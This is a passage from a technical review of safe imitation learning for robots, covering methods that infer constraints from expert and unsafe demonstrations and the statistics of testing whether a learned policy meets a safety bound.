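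On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, or less than one wrong cell in 25. Two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. But separating experts into types seems to contribute little to this advantage. In a further test on 50 datasets with two real types, MOCI's error was 0.0233 when it was set to find two types and 0.0267 when it was set to find one, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 across datasets. The designer also has to choose the number of types in advance.

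Shah and colleagues got the fewest false prohibitions with the highest threshold they tried, 2. But a high threshold makes the learner miss real prohibitions, which is usually the worse mistake when safety matters. In the four-path example, a learner with a threshold of 2 would fail to prohibit even the red patch.

### Evidence from actions that beat the expert

An expert who passes up an obvious improvement probably has a reason. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this idea to find unsafe states without sending a robot into them. The program learns a model of the dynamics from recordings of the expert, then randomly changes the expert's actions over stretches of 24 steps. If the model predicts that the changed actions would bring a higher reward than the original ones, including an estimate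 of later rewards, the program treats the predicted stretch as unsafe.

The justification assumes an optimal expert and an exact model. If the changed actions were safe and could lead to a safe finish, the expert could have used them and earned more reward. That would contradict optimality, so at least one step must violate a constraint. The argument doesn't show which step, and the program trains the average over the whole stretch to count as unsafe. If the expert is slightly suboptimal, a safe improvement will look like a violation.

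In four simulated mazes, the new method's inferred unsafe regions matched the true ones better than those of ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe policies. The intersection over union of the inferred and true regions averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner using the inferred regions spent 4–9% of its steps inside the true unsafe region, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. A planner that knew the true regions still spent up to 6% of its steps there because the controller cut across corners.

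The method also reduced violations by 35–97% relative to ICSDICE on five simulated walking robots. However, the robots' final policies learned partly from 200,000 steps of data that could include violations, so the title's claim applies only to the stage that infers the constraints.

The learner had access to the true reward in all these tests. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing it with a neural network trained either on reward values alone or on both the values and their rates of change. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps.

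| Task | True reward | Model of values | Model of values and rates of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with limited joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah with a position limit | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

An inaccurate reward can therefore make the inferred constraints much less accurate. This was also an easy version of the problem, because the networks learned from true reward values. An apprentice would have to infer the reward from the same demonstrations it uses to infer the constraints.

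In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also let the learner observe task rewards but not costs. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns a cautious policy without inferring explicit constraints. A classifier estimates whether the demonstrators would visit each state. The agent receives the task reward in states classified as ones they would visit, and a penalty instead of the reward in other states.

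SafeQIL also limits the value it estimates for an unfamiliar action. The ceiling is the estimated value of the demonstrated action at the closest demonstrated state. For example, if that action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 5, the ceiling with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Estimating the unfamiliar action's value at 8 then adds a training loss of (8 − 5.5)² = 6.25, while an estimate of 4 adds none. The agent can still prefer an unfamiliar action that leads back to familiar states, so it can learn to recover after a mistake.

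Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a version of this ceiling for a classifier that gives a definite yes or no, assuming that no policy can do better than the demonstrators from a state they visited. When the classifications are uncertain, training encourages the ceiling but does not guarantee it. SafeQIL also produces no set of unsafe states, so its users have nothing to give a model checker or reuse in a different task.

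### Treating everything unlike the expert as unsafe

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, ask for much less information. Their learner sees only the states that the expert passes through, with no rewards, actions or safety labels. From these it learns a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the condition on a move from s to s′ is

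h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α·h(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an agent at h = 1 may drop to 0.8 in one step, and from there to 0.64. It can approach the boundary only more and more slowly. If it is already in an unsafe state with h = −1, it has to get back to at least −0.8 on the next step. Control engineers usually design such functions by hand and prove that some action always satisfies the condition.

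Here the barrier function h replaces the discriminator used in adversarial methods such as GAIL. Training raises h in the expert's states and lowers it in the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for moves that satisfy the barrier condition. This treats everything the learner does as unsafe, including behaviour that is harmless but different from the expert's. As the learner improves, the same states can appear in both the expert's data and its own. The paper acknowledges that the result may be too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the safe ways to do a task. It also doesn't prove that the learned function satisfies the condition everywhere, so the function lacks the guarantee of a hand-designed barrier.

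The results are nevertheless encouraging. After training in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, a small robot had to reach a goal past real obstacles in new arrangements. Each method had 20 trials. MPAIL is an adversarial method that plans ahead with a model.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 |
| GAIL with a barrier function | 1 | 0 |
| MPAIL | 0 | 6 |
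| MPAIL with a barrier function | 13 | 0 |

With the barrier function, only MPAIL, the planning method, was both safe and useful in a simulation with a wall that was absent from training. The barrier function cut MPAIL's collisions from 12.3% to zero, though its average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.338. It also cut GAIL's collisions from 20.5% to zero, but GAIL almost never completed the task. A third method, AIRL, had no collisions with or without the barrier function.

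These trials tested navigation around obstacles, where the learner gets stuck against walls and the expert does not, so behaviour that differed from the expert's was a good sign of danger. It would be a less reliable sign in a task with many safe solutions. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that a designer with recordings of unsafe behaviour could add them to the unsafe side of the training data, but they did not test this.

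## Learning from recorded trajectories marked as unsafe

A company that runs delivery robots may have thousands of recordings, plus incident reports that identify which runs went wrong but not the step where the trouble began. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) calls such runs non-preferred and gives vehicle accidents and toxic content reported by chatbot users as examples. The learner has these marked runs, a larger set of unmarked ones, and no reward or cost for any step. It also has to learn offline, without trying actions to see what happens. The marked runs directly show some of the behavior to avoid, which methods that learn constraints from safe runs alone have to infer.

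Early work on learning from failures still looked for a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to use both successful and failed demonstrations. It looks for a reward whose policy has feature expectations similar to those of the successes and different from those of the failures. For instance, if failed runs spend 3 steps on the verge on average and successful ones spend 0.5, time on the verge tends to get a negative weight. Zhou and Li later used a similar method with counterexamples computed from a model instead of recorded failures. The 2016 method sets no limit on the unsafe probability. Unlike the later offline methods, it also needs hand-chosen features and a way to compute the best policy for each candidate reward, which usually means a model or simulator.

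### Subtracting the bad runs

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, treat the unmarked recordings as a mixture of good and bad runs. If the bad runs in the mixture behave like the marked ones and make up a known share α of it, the learner can subtract them and imitate the rest. Let U be the frequency of a state-action pair in the unmarked runs and N its frequency in the marked ones. Its frequency in the good runs is then

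(U − αN) / (1 − α)

Suppose the true share of bad runs is 0.3. The table gives the weights for three actions under this share and under a wrong guess of 0.4.

| Action | Unmarked runs | Marked runs | Weight, α = 0.3 | Weight, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.014 | −0.033 |
| Slow down | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.134 | 0.153 |
| Ford the stream | 0.10 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.167 |

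Plain behavioural cloning would copy all three actions equally often. After the subtraction, the learner hardly ever cuts the corner, since (0.10 − 0.3 × 0.30)/0.7 = 0.014. With α = 0.4 this weight becomes negative, which is impossible for a frequency, so the program has to raise it to zero or just above.

The designer has to supply α, and the data give only an upper limit. Here α can't exceed 0.10/0.30, or one third, because a higher share would make a frequency negative. Overestimating α removes some harmless actions that good and bad runs share, but underestimating it is worse for safety. With α = 0.1, for example, cutting the corner gets a weight of 0.078, more than five times its true frequency in the good runs.

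In continuous problems the learner can't count frequencies, so SafeDICE trains a classifier to distinguish marked steps from unmarked ones. It converts the classifier's output into the ratio of a step's frequency in good runs to its frequency in unmarked runs. For cutting the corner, the ideal output is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. An output of 0.70 would triple the action's weight, from 0.014 to 0.043. SafeDICE then uses the logarithm of the ratio as a kind of reward and learns a value for each state, so that an action also gets credit for leading to states that are common in good runs. It trains the policy by behavioural cloning on the unmarked runs, with these values as weights.

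This procedure has no setting for p*. If α were exact and the marked runs were representative, the learner would imitate the good runs, including whatever risk they contain. If the marked runs are not representative, the subtraction can increase the weight of a dangerous action. In the last row of the table, no marked run includes fording the stream, so its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.143 even if fording is dangerous.

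### Finding the risky steps in a marked run

A marked run may contain hundreds of harmless steps and only a few dangerous ones. SafeMIL tries to find the dangerous ones with multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which the labels apply to groups of examples. It draws a group of K marked runs and a group of K unmarked runs, and gives each group the score

S = (1/K) Σ over runs Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)

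where c is a neural network that assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each step. Training adjusts c to reduce

−log( exp(S_marked) / (exp(S_marked) + exp(S_unmarked)) )

which is small when the marked group has the higher score.

For example, suppose every run has 100 steps, bad runs spend 2 of them running a red light, and half of the unmarked runs are bad. Let p be the cost that the network assigns to a step through a red light and q the cost of an ordinary step. Ignoring discounting, the average total cost is 2p + 98q for marked runs and p + 99q for unmarked runs. The difference is p − q, so training raises the cost of running red lights and lowers the cost of ordinary driving, even though no individual steps are marked. Training also raises the cost of anything else that is more common in the marked runs. If most incidents happened in the rain, the network would learn that driving in the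 rain is risky.

SafeMIL compares groups of short pieces, 5 or 10 steps long, rather than whole runs, which take a lot of computation to process. Many pieces of a marked run are harmless, so comparing single pieces can be misleading, but large groups average this out. With 128 pieces of 5 steps in the example above, a marked group contains about 13 red-light steps and an unmarked group about 6.

The policy is again trained by behavioural cloning on the unmarked runs. Each run gets the weight exp(−C/β), where C is its total predicted cost and β is 0.5 in the experiments. A run with a predicted cost of 1 therefore counts 0.135 times as much as a run with a predicted cost of 0.

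Burnwal and colleagues prove that a marked group scores higher than an unmarked one with probability 1 − (1−g)ᴷ, where g is the share of good runs in the unmarked data and K is the number of runs in a group. For g = 0.5 and K = 8, this probability is 99.6%. The proof assumes that all bad runs have similar costs, but the costs must be almost equal for a single good run among eight to lower the unmarked group's score below the marked group's. The theorem covers only the order of the scores and does not bound the probability that the policy behaves unsafely.

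The experiments used 50 marked and 200 unmarked runs per task from DSRL, a public collection of recordings for research on safe reinforcement learning. The bad runs came from the quarter with the highest costs and the good runs from the quarter with the lowest, and all had a fairly high reward. Leaving out runs with middling costs suits SafeDICE's assumption that every run is either good or bad. None of the methods in the table was given rewards or costs, but the reference policy came from COptiDICE, an offline method that needs the true value of both at every step. The table gives each method's average cost per episode minus that of the reference, so lower is better. The "Preference" method learns to score pieces of unmarked runs above pieces of marked ones and uses the scores as weights.

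| Task | Plain copying | SafeDICE | Preference | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling inside boundaries | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the three speed-limit tasks and kept most of the reward. It was much worse than the preference method at circling, and no safer than plain copying at pressing buttons. Burnwal and colleagues summarise the results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. This number is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of differences from a reference policy, and every method had a lower cost than the reference on the button task. In the worst fifth of runs on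 that task, though, SafeMIL's cost was 97 above the reference.

### Using a learned cost as a constraint

Real recordings usually include many runs that are neither safe nor very dangerous. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows for this by assuming only that the unmarked runs earn high rewards and have a lower average cost than the marked ones. Its method also learns a cost network by comparing marked pieces with unmarked ones, but it compares single 5-step pieces instead of groups. A second training term gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations. Removing this term made the policies less safe on every task except Swimmer.

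SafeMIL uses the predicted cost only to decide which recorded runs to copy. OSIL also learns Q(s,a), the total predicted cost expected after taking action a in state s, so it can penalise an action that leads to danger several steps later. It states the problem as a constrained MDP:

minimise −E[log π(a|s)] over the recorded steps, subject to E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))] ≤ b

The objective is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the constraint limits the predicted cost from the starting states. In place of the missing reward, Burnwal and colleagues rely on a theorem about staying close to the recorded behaviour. The policy's return is at least that of the recorded behaviour minus

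(2ε/(1−γ)) · √D

where D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest gain or loss in return from a single change of action. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the possible loss is 20ε. The theorem limits only the loss of reward. Its guarantee is strongest for a policy that copies the recordings exactly, including the unsafe ones.

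The program minimises the cloning loss plus a penalty weight times Q. The weight depends on how the predicted cost of the policy's first action compares with that of the recorded action. If the policy's cost is 0.5 higher in every starting state, the weight is 1.65 times its base value, and if it is 0.5 lower, the weight is 0.61 times its base value. The penalty pushes the policy towards safer actions, but the limit b does not appear in the loss, so the loss doesn't enforce any particular limit.

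Even if the limit b were enforced, it would be hard to relate to an unsafe probability. The cost network learns only from differences between pieces of equal length, so adding 0.2 to the cost of every step would leave that part of the training loss unchanged. A limit of 5 on the predicted cost could therefore be strict or loose. The designer has to estimate the unsafe probability by testing the finished policy.

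The experiments used the same six tasks as SafeMIL, with 50 marked runs per task, but the unmarked data included every run with a fairly high reward. The circling task had 673 such runs. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best baseline by the paper's measure. It also came close to a reference policy from the Constrained Decision Transformer, which had the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did little better than plain copying on most tasks, as we would expect if runs with middling costs break its assumption. The comparison did not include SafeMIL.

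Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the true costs in place of the learned ones. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks. The true costs gave a better policy on the circling task, so errors in the learned costs hurt performance somewhat. On the remaining two tasks, the policies trained with learned costs had low cost but earned less reward.

### Combining a safe expert with a fast one

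Some archives also contain runs that someone has marked as good in one respect. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use recordings of a safe expert who may be slow, recordings of a skilled expert who may be unsafe, and a large set of unmarked runs. Their learner matches the skilled expert as closely as it can while staying among the state-action pairs that the safe expert uses:

minimise KL(d ‖ d_P), subject to d(s,a) = 0 wherever d_S(s,a) = 0

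Here d is the learner's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, and d_P and d_S are those of the skilled expert and the safe expert.

The constraint limits where the learner may go, but not how often it goes there. Suppose a robot chooses once among three routes. The skilled expert takes a dangerous shortcut 70% of the time, a quick safe lane 28% and a slow lane 2%. The safe expert takes the quick lane 5% of the time and the slow lane 95%. DexDICE removes the shortcut and keeps the skilled expert's proportions between the other two, so the robot takes the quick lane 93% of the time. If the learner had to match both experts' frequencies with equal weight, it would take the quick lane only 46% of the time, because the safe expert seldom uses it.

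In practice the learner has to estimate which pairs the safe expert would use. A classifier compares the safe expert's steps with the unmarked ones, and the program accepts every step that scores above a threshold. The designer sets the threshold through κ, the fraction of the safe expert's steps that the program may reject. Most of the experiments used κ = 0.01.

DexDICE comes with the strongest safety theorem of the methods covered here. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that stays entirely within the accepted steps never enters the unsafe region. The theorem requires the safe expert's steps to be safe without exception, the classifier's error to be small everywhere, and κ to be larger than

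κ₀ + √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

where κ₀ is the fraction of safe steps that even a perfect classifier would score low, and n is the number of independent steps from the safe expert. With κ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and κ₀ = 0, n has to be above 18,400. The main experiments used only ten safe runs, and successive steps of a run are far from independent, so they can hardly have met this condition. The recordings also broke the first requirement. A run counted as safe if its total cost was below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so safe runs could include some unsafe steps.

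The theorem doesn't cover the trained policy in any case. The final step is weighted behavioural cloning, which produces a policy that can occasionally take any action. In a test on six tasks, 14.9% of the policy's steps fell outside the accepted set. A run-time filter that moved each action towards the accepted set cut this to 0.9% but lowered the average return from 0.650 to 0.623. Because some steps still fell outside the set, the theorem gives no bound on the unsafe probability even with the filter.

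Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to drive past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including 10 that were deliberately aggressive and 10 that were deliberately cautious. The learned policy reached the goal in all 10 trials and never came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious runs alone took more than twice as long and was too close to an obstacle in 3.8% of its steps. These results are encouraging, but ten safe trials are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a probability of up to 26% that any given run is unsafe.

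### The comparison over 38 tasks

The main simulated test used 38 DSRL tasks, each with ten safe runs, ten high-return runs, and between 651 and 5,728 unmarked runs. A method passed a task if its average cost, rather than its unsafe probability, stayed within the limit. With κ fixed at 0.01, DexDICE passed 31 tasks. Choosing the best κ for each task after seeing the results would have raised the total to 36, but a designer couldn't do that without testing unsafe policies.

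The table compares this result with those of methods that had different information. CDT is the Constrained Decision Transformer, and ICSDICE is the constraint-inference method that learns from recordings. TraC classifies whole runs by their rewards and costs, and FISOR uses costs to rule out actions that could lead to a violation. FISOR-IL is an imitation version of FISOR.

| Method | Rewards and costs it received | Tasks over the limit |
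|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | None | 7 |
| SafeDICE | None | 20 |
| ICSDICE | True rewards | 22 |
| COptiDICE | True rewards and costs | 19 |
| CDT | True rewards and costs | 18 |
| TraC | True rewards and costs | 8 |
| FISOR | True rewards and costs | 4 |
| FISOR-IL | Costs, either true or estimated | 3 |

The paper's text describes FISOR-IL's costs as true, but its results table lists them as estimated. FISOR and FISOR-IL were safer than DexDICE, though Seo and colleagues report that both methods lost a good deal of reward.

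SafeDICE broke the limit on 20 tasks, four of them by less than 10%. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the runs marked as unsafe, which covered too little of the unsafe behaviour. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding more marked runs. SafeDICE also learned from different recordings, so the gap of 13 tasks may be partly because examples of safe behaviour are more useful.

A fairer comparison gives every method the same recordings. A variant of the older method DemoDICE matches the frequencies of both experts. It passed 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, but earned less reward. Among the methods that passed, DexDICE had the highest or tied-highest return on 19 tasks, compared with 9 for this variant. The support constraint therefore seems to improve performance more than safety.

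### Dangers that the recordings leave out

Runs marked as unsafe can only help a learner avoid the dangers they contain. A company whose robots have never encountered ice has no marked runs on ice. A model checker, by contrast, can find a path into danger that nobody has taken. When Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of marked runs for the circling task from 50 to 5, OSIL became steadily less safe, though it still did better than the other methods. It also got worse as the share of wrongly marked runs rose towards 50%.

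High-return runs are often unsafe because violating the constraints can raise the return. In one DSRL circling task, 72% of the unmarked runs had a high return and 19% were safe, but only 2% were both safe and high-return. A learner that copies the high-return runs there will mostly copy violations. DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on this task, but its return was 0.27, compared with 0.75 for copying the skilled expert. In a separate experiment on six tasks, it performed poorly when only 5% of the skilled expert's runs were safe or when it had only two safe runs to learn from.

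The runs marked as unsafe also need a high return. Otherwise the learner may learn to avoid poor performance rather than danger. Burnwal and colleagues tried marked runs with high costs and low rewards on two tasks, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and 50 runs are too few to cover all of these as well as the dangers. Marking every disappointing run as non-preferred could therefore produce a less safe robot than marking only the safety incidents.

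All the offline methods have trouble with states that appear in no recording, since cloning applies only to recorded steps. Burnwal and colleagues accept large differences from the recorded behaviour in rarely visited states because the agent is unlikely to reach them. This argument is weak for safety, since the moments just before an accident may be among the rarest in the data. DexDICE's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the policy never leaves the behaviour covered by the unmarked runs. DexDICE's run-time filter can't ensure this, because the robot may reach a state where the classifier accepts no action.

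## Testing whether the learned policy is safe and still does the task

The offline methods give no usable bound on their policies' unsafe probability, and most of the other guarantees hold only for a model of the environment. A designer therefore has to test a policy before relying on it. The designer first sets the requirement and the test conditions, then measures the unsafe probability and the task performance, compares both with a few baselines, and repeats the measurements under changed conditions.

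### Fixing the test in advance

The safety requirement specifies the unsafe states, how many steps count, where runs start and the value of p*. A test plan adds the number of runs, the confidence level and the maximum number of unsafe runs allowed for a pass. It also needs rules, set before testing, for unclear cases, such as a run that an operator stops just before a likely crash. Otherwise, a tester could decide how to count these runs after seeing the results and make an unsafe policy pass.

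The test plan should describe the whole system, not only the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that changing the control rate or the policy's observation history changes the system under test. Passing at 20 decisions per second therefore doesn't count as passing at 10. The survey also cites earlier work that found poor reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure.

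### Errors in a model built from samples

A model checker uses the recursion given earlier to compute the exact unsafe probability, but only for the model. In the 8 × 8 grid, the model is the whole environment, so the 4.2% that Zhou and Li verified is the true probability. For cart-pole and mountain-car, they built the model from samples, and small errors in such a model add up over a run.

Suppose every next-state distribution in the model is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most 0.001. One can then simulate the model and the environment side by side so that, while both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999. The chance that they separate within 64 steps is at most 64 × 0.001 = 0.064. A run can be safe in one and unsafe in the other only if they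 separate, so the two unsafe probabilities differ by at most 6.4 percentage points. The exact worst case is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6.2 points.

With a model of this accuracy, the true figure in the environment could exceed the verified one by 6.4 percentage points. A verified 4.2% could therefore be as high as 10.6%, and even a verified 0% would not establish a 5% bound. The possible difference grows with the length of the run. Over the 200 steps of a cart-pole run, the same error per step allows a difference of 18 points, so the cart-pole policy with a verified 0.04% could have a true figure of about 18%.

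It takes a great deal of data to make a model this accurate. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) gives a sufficient number of visits to each state. After correcting a fraction that the paper prints upside down, it is

log(2m²/δ) / (2ε²)

where m is the number of states, ε is the largest error in any one transition probability and δ is the chance of missing that accuracy. For a policy on a grid with 64 states, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, each state needs about six million visits. Even that doesn't quite guarantee a total variation of 0.001, because errors in several transitions from the same state can add up.

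By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 366 test runs of the policy are enough for 95% confidence that its unsafe probability is at most 6.4 percentage points above the observed rate. Test runs are therefore a far more efficient way to judge a single policy. With a model, however, a designer can check any number of policies without new runs and can find paths into danger that no test run took.

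The 6.4-point limit is also pessimistic, because it assumes every error is as large as possible and increases the danger. A more precise method replaces each estimated transition probability with a confidence interval, then computes the policy's unsafe probability under the worst values the intervals allow. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes how to divide the permitted error among the intervals. The 8 × 8 grid with five actions has 64 × 5 × 64 = 20,480 possible transitions. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are right, each one may be wrong with probability 0.05/20,480, or about 1 in 400,000. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this makes each interval only about twice as wide as one with 95% confidence on its own.

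Designers often know that some transitions share a cause. In the grid, the chance of a random move is 20% in every cell, so designers can combine data from all cells into one estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this idea to transitions that depend on the same unknown quantities in different ways. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and its position determines how much each channel matters. Every observed transition narrows the range for the two reliabilities, which tightens the estimates for places the rover has rarely visited.

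Transitions that never occurred in the data are a particular danger. If a robot passed a junction 1,000 times without sliding into the ditch, a model built from raw frequencies gives the slide a probability of zero, and a model checker will never find that path. But the data are compatible with a probability of up to 0.3% per visit. Using an interval from 0 to 0.3% accounts for this possibility over a fixed number of steps. When the number of steps has no limit, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that finite data generally can't give a guarantee unless the designer knows which transitions are possible or how small their probabilities can be. A common workaround, used in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to assume that every possible transition has at least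 some minimum probability. Under that assumption, if the lower limits for the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus the minimum, no other next state is possible.

### How many test runs a bound needs

Suppose a tester runs a policy n times from randomly drawn starting states and k runs become unsafe. The exact 95% upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run is the value of p at which k or fewer unsafe runs would occur with probability 5%. If no run is unsafe, p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. To get a limit of 5% or lower, the tester therefore needs at least 59 runs, all of them safe, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.85%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995 safe runs.

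| Unsafe runs | Runs needed for "below 5%" | Runs needed for "below 1%" | Runs needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The shortest test is often a poor choice because many good policies fail it. A policy with a true unsafe probability of 2% is well within a 5% bound, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 runs with none unsafe. With a test of 208 runs that allows up to 5 unsafe ones, the same policy passes 76% of the time, and a policy with a 5% unsafe probability still passes less than 5% of the time. The tester has to choose between these plans before the first run.

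Papers compute these limits in different ways, which makes small tests hard to compare. After ten runs with no failure, the exact 95% limit is 26% if one-sided and 31% if two-sided. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 28%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) assumes that all success rates are equally likely before the test and updates on the results, which would put the 95% limit at 24%. Ten runs are far too few to establish a 5% bound by any of these methods.

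All of these limits assume independent runs. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. For example, 59 runs on one dry afternoon are closer to a single test than to 59 independent tests of the robot's working conditions. The limits also apply only to the policy that was tested, so a policy retrained with a different random seed needs its own runs.

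Pooling results across tasks can hide a dangerous task. If a robot does ten tasks 100 times each, and 20 runs of one task are unsafe while all other runs are safe, the pooled unsafe rate is 2%, with an upper confidence limit of about 2.9%. The robot passes a 5% bound even though a fifth of its runs on that one task are unsafe.

### Testing many policies and repeating the test

A designer who runs CEGAL with several bounds, or trains with several random seeds, gets many candidate policies. Suppose there are 20, each with an unsafe probability just above 5%, and each is tested on 59 runs. Each has a 4.85% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9515²⁰, or about 63%. The designer would then probably use that policy and report it as safe with 95% confidence.

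One remedy is to divide the permitted error by 20, which raises the test to 117 runs without failure for each candidate, or 2,340 in total. It usually takes fewer runs to choose one candidate using a first set of runs and then test only that candidate on 59 fresh runs. Runs from the first set must not count towards the 59.

Choosing a policy by model checking has a similar problem if the model is estimated from samples. The candidate with the lowest computed unsafe probability is likely to be one whose risk the model underestimates. The interval method avoids this because, if every interval contains the true value, its worst-case figure is valid for all policies at once.

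Repeating a test until it succeeds also increases the error. Suppose a tester follows the limits in the table, planning 59 runs with no failures but extending the test to 93 runs after one failure and to 124 after a second. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% then passes about 9.3% of the time. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in most earlier work on checking models learned from samples, where programs gather data, compute intervals and repeat until the answer is precise enough. They replace the intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the program checks the data. Their tool needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

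### Recent methods for testing robots with few trials

Real robot trials are slow, and researchers seldom run more than 60 per policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that compares two policies by their success rates. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and an error rate beforehand, and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

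A later method, N-SCORE, also uses partial progress. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. N-SCORE starts with a score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). Here r₁ and r₀ are the progress of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and the program sets ξ using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, this takes eight pairs in a row in which the new policy completes the task and the old one makes no progress. On robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a standard fixed-length test.

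These methods show which of two policies is better, but both may still break the bound. A tester can use the same principle to check one policy against a bound of 5%. After each run, the tester multiplies the score by 1 + λ(0.05 − x), where x is 1 if the run was unsafe and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8, a safe run multiplies the score by 1.04 and an unsafe one by 0.24. The score reaches 20 after 77 safe runs, or after 113 safe runs and one unsafe one. A fixed test needs only 59 or 93 runs, but here the tester may look at the score after every run. If λ is at its maximum of 1/0.95, the test is equivalent to the fixed test with 59 runs, because one unsafe run reduces the score to zero and 59 safe runs bring it to 20.

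Simulation can replace some of the real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) repeat each real trial in a simulator with the same objects and starting position, and use the differences to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated runs. Suppose 3% of 10,000 simulated runs are unsafe. In another 100 trials, each run both in the real world and in simulation, 4 of the real runs and 2 of the simulated ones are unsafe. The correction is 2 percentage points, so the estimate is 5%. The confidence intervals remain valid when the simulator is wrong, but a very poor simulator doesn't reduce the need for real trials. In their experiments on task performance, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%.

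The saving could be smaller for rare accidents. If the simulator lacks a hazard that causes accidents in 3% of real runs, extra simulated runs would not reveal it, and there is about a 5% chance that 100 real trials would include no such accident.

### Failures that are too rare to count

When failures are very rare, even simulation can be too slow. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.036% for a walking robot. At that rate, a tester needs an average of about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

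Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Suppose 1% of a robot's runs start on ice, 3% of those are unsafe, and all other runs are safe. The true unsafe probability is 0.03%, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about 3 unsafe ones. If the tester starts half of the 10,000 runs on ice, about 150 are unsafe. Each icy run is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 150 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.03%, but it is much less noisy than one from ordinary runs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) applies a more elaborate version to an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground.

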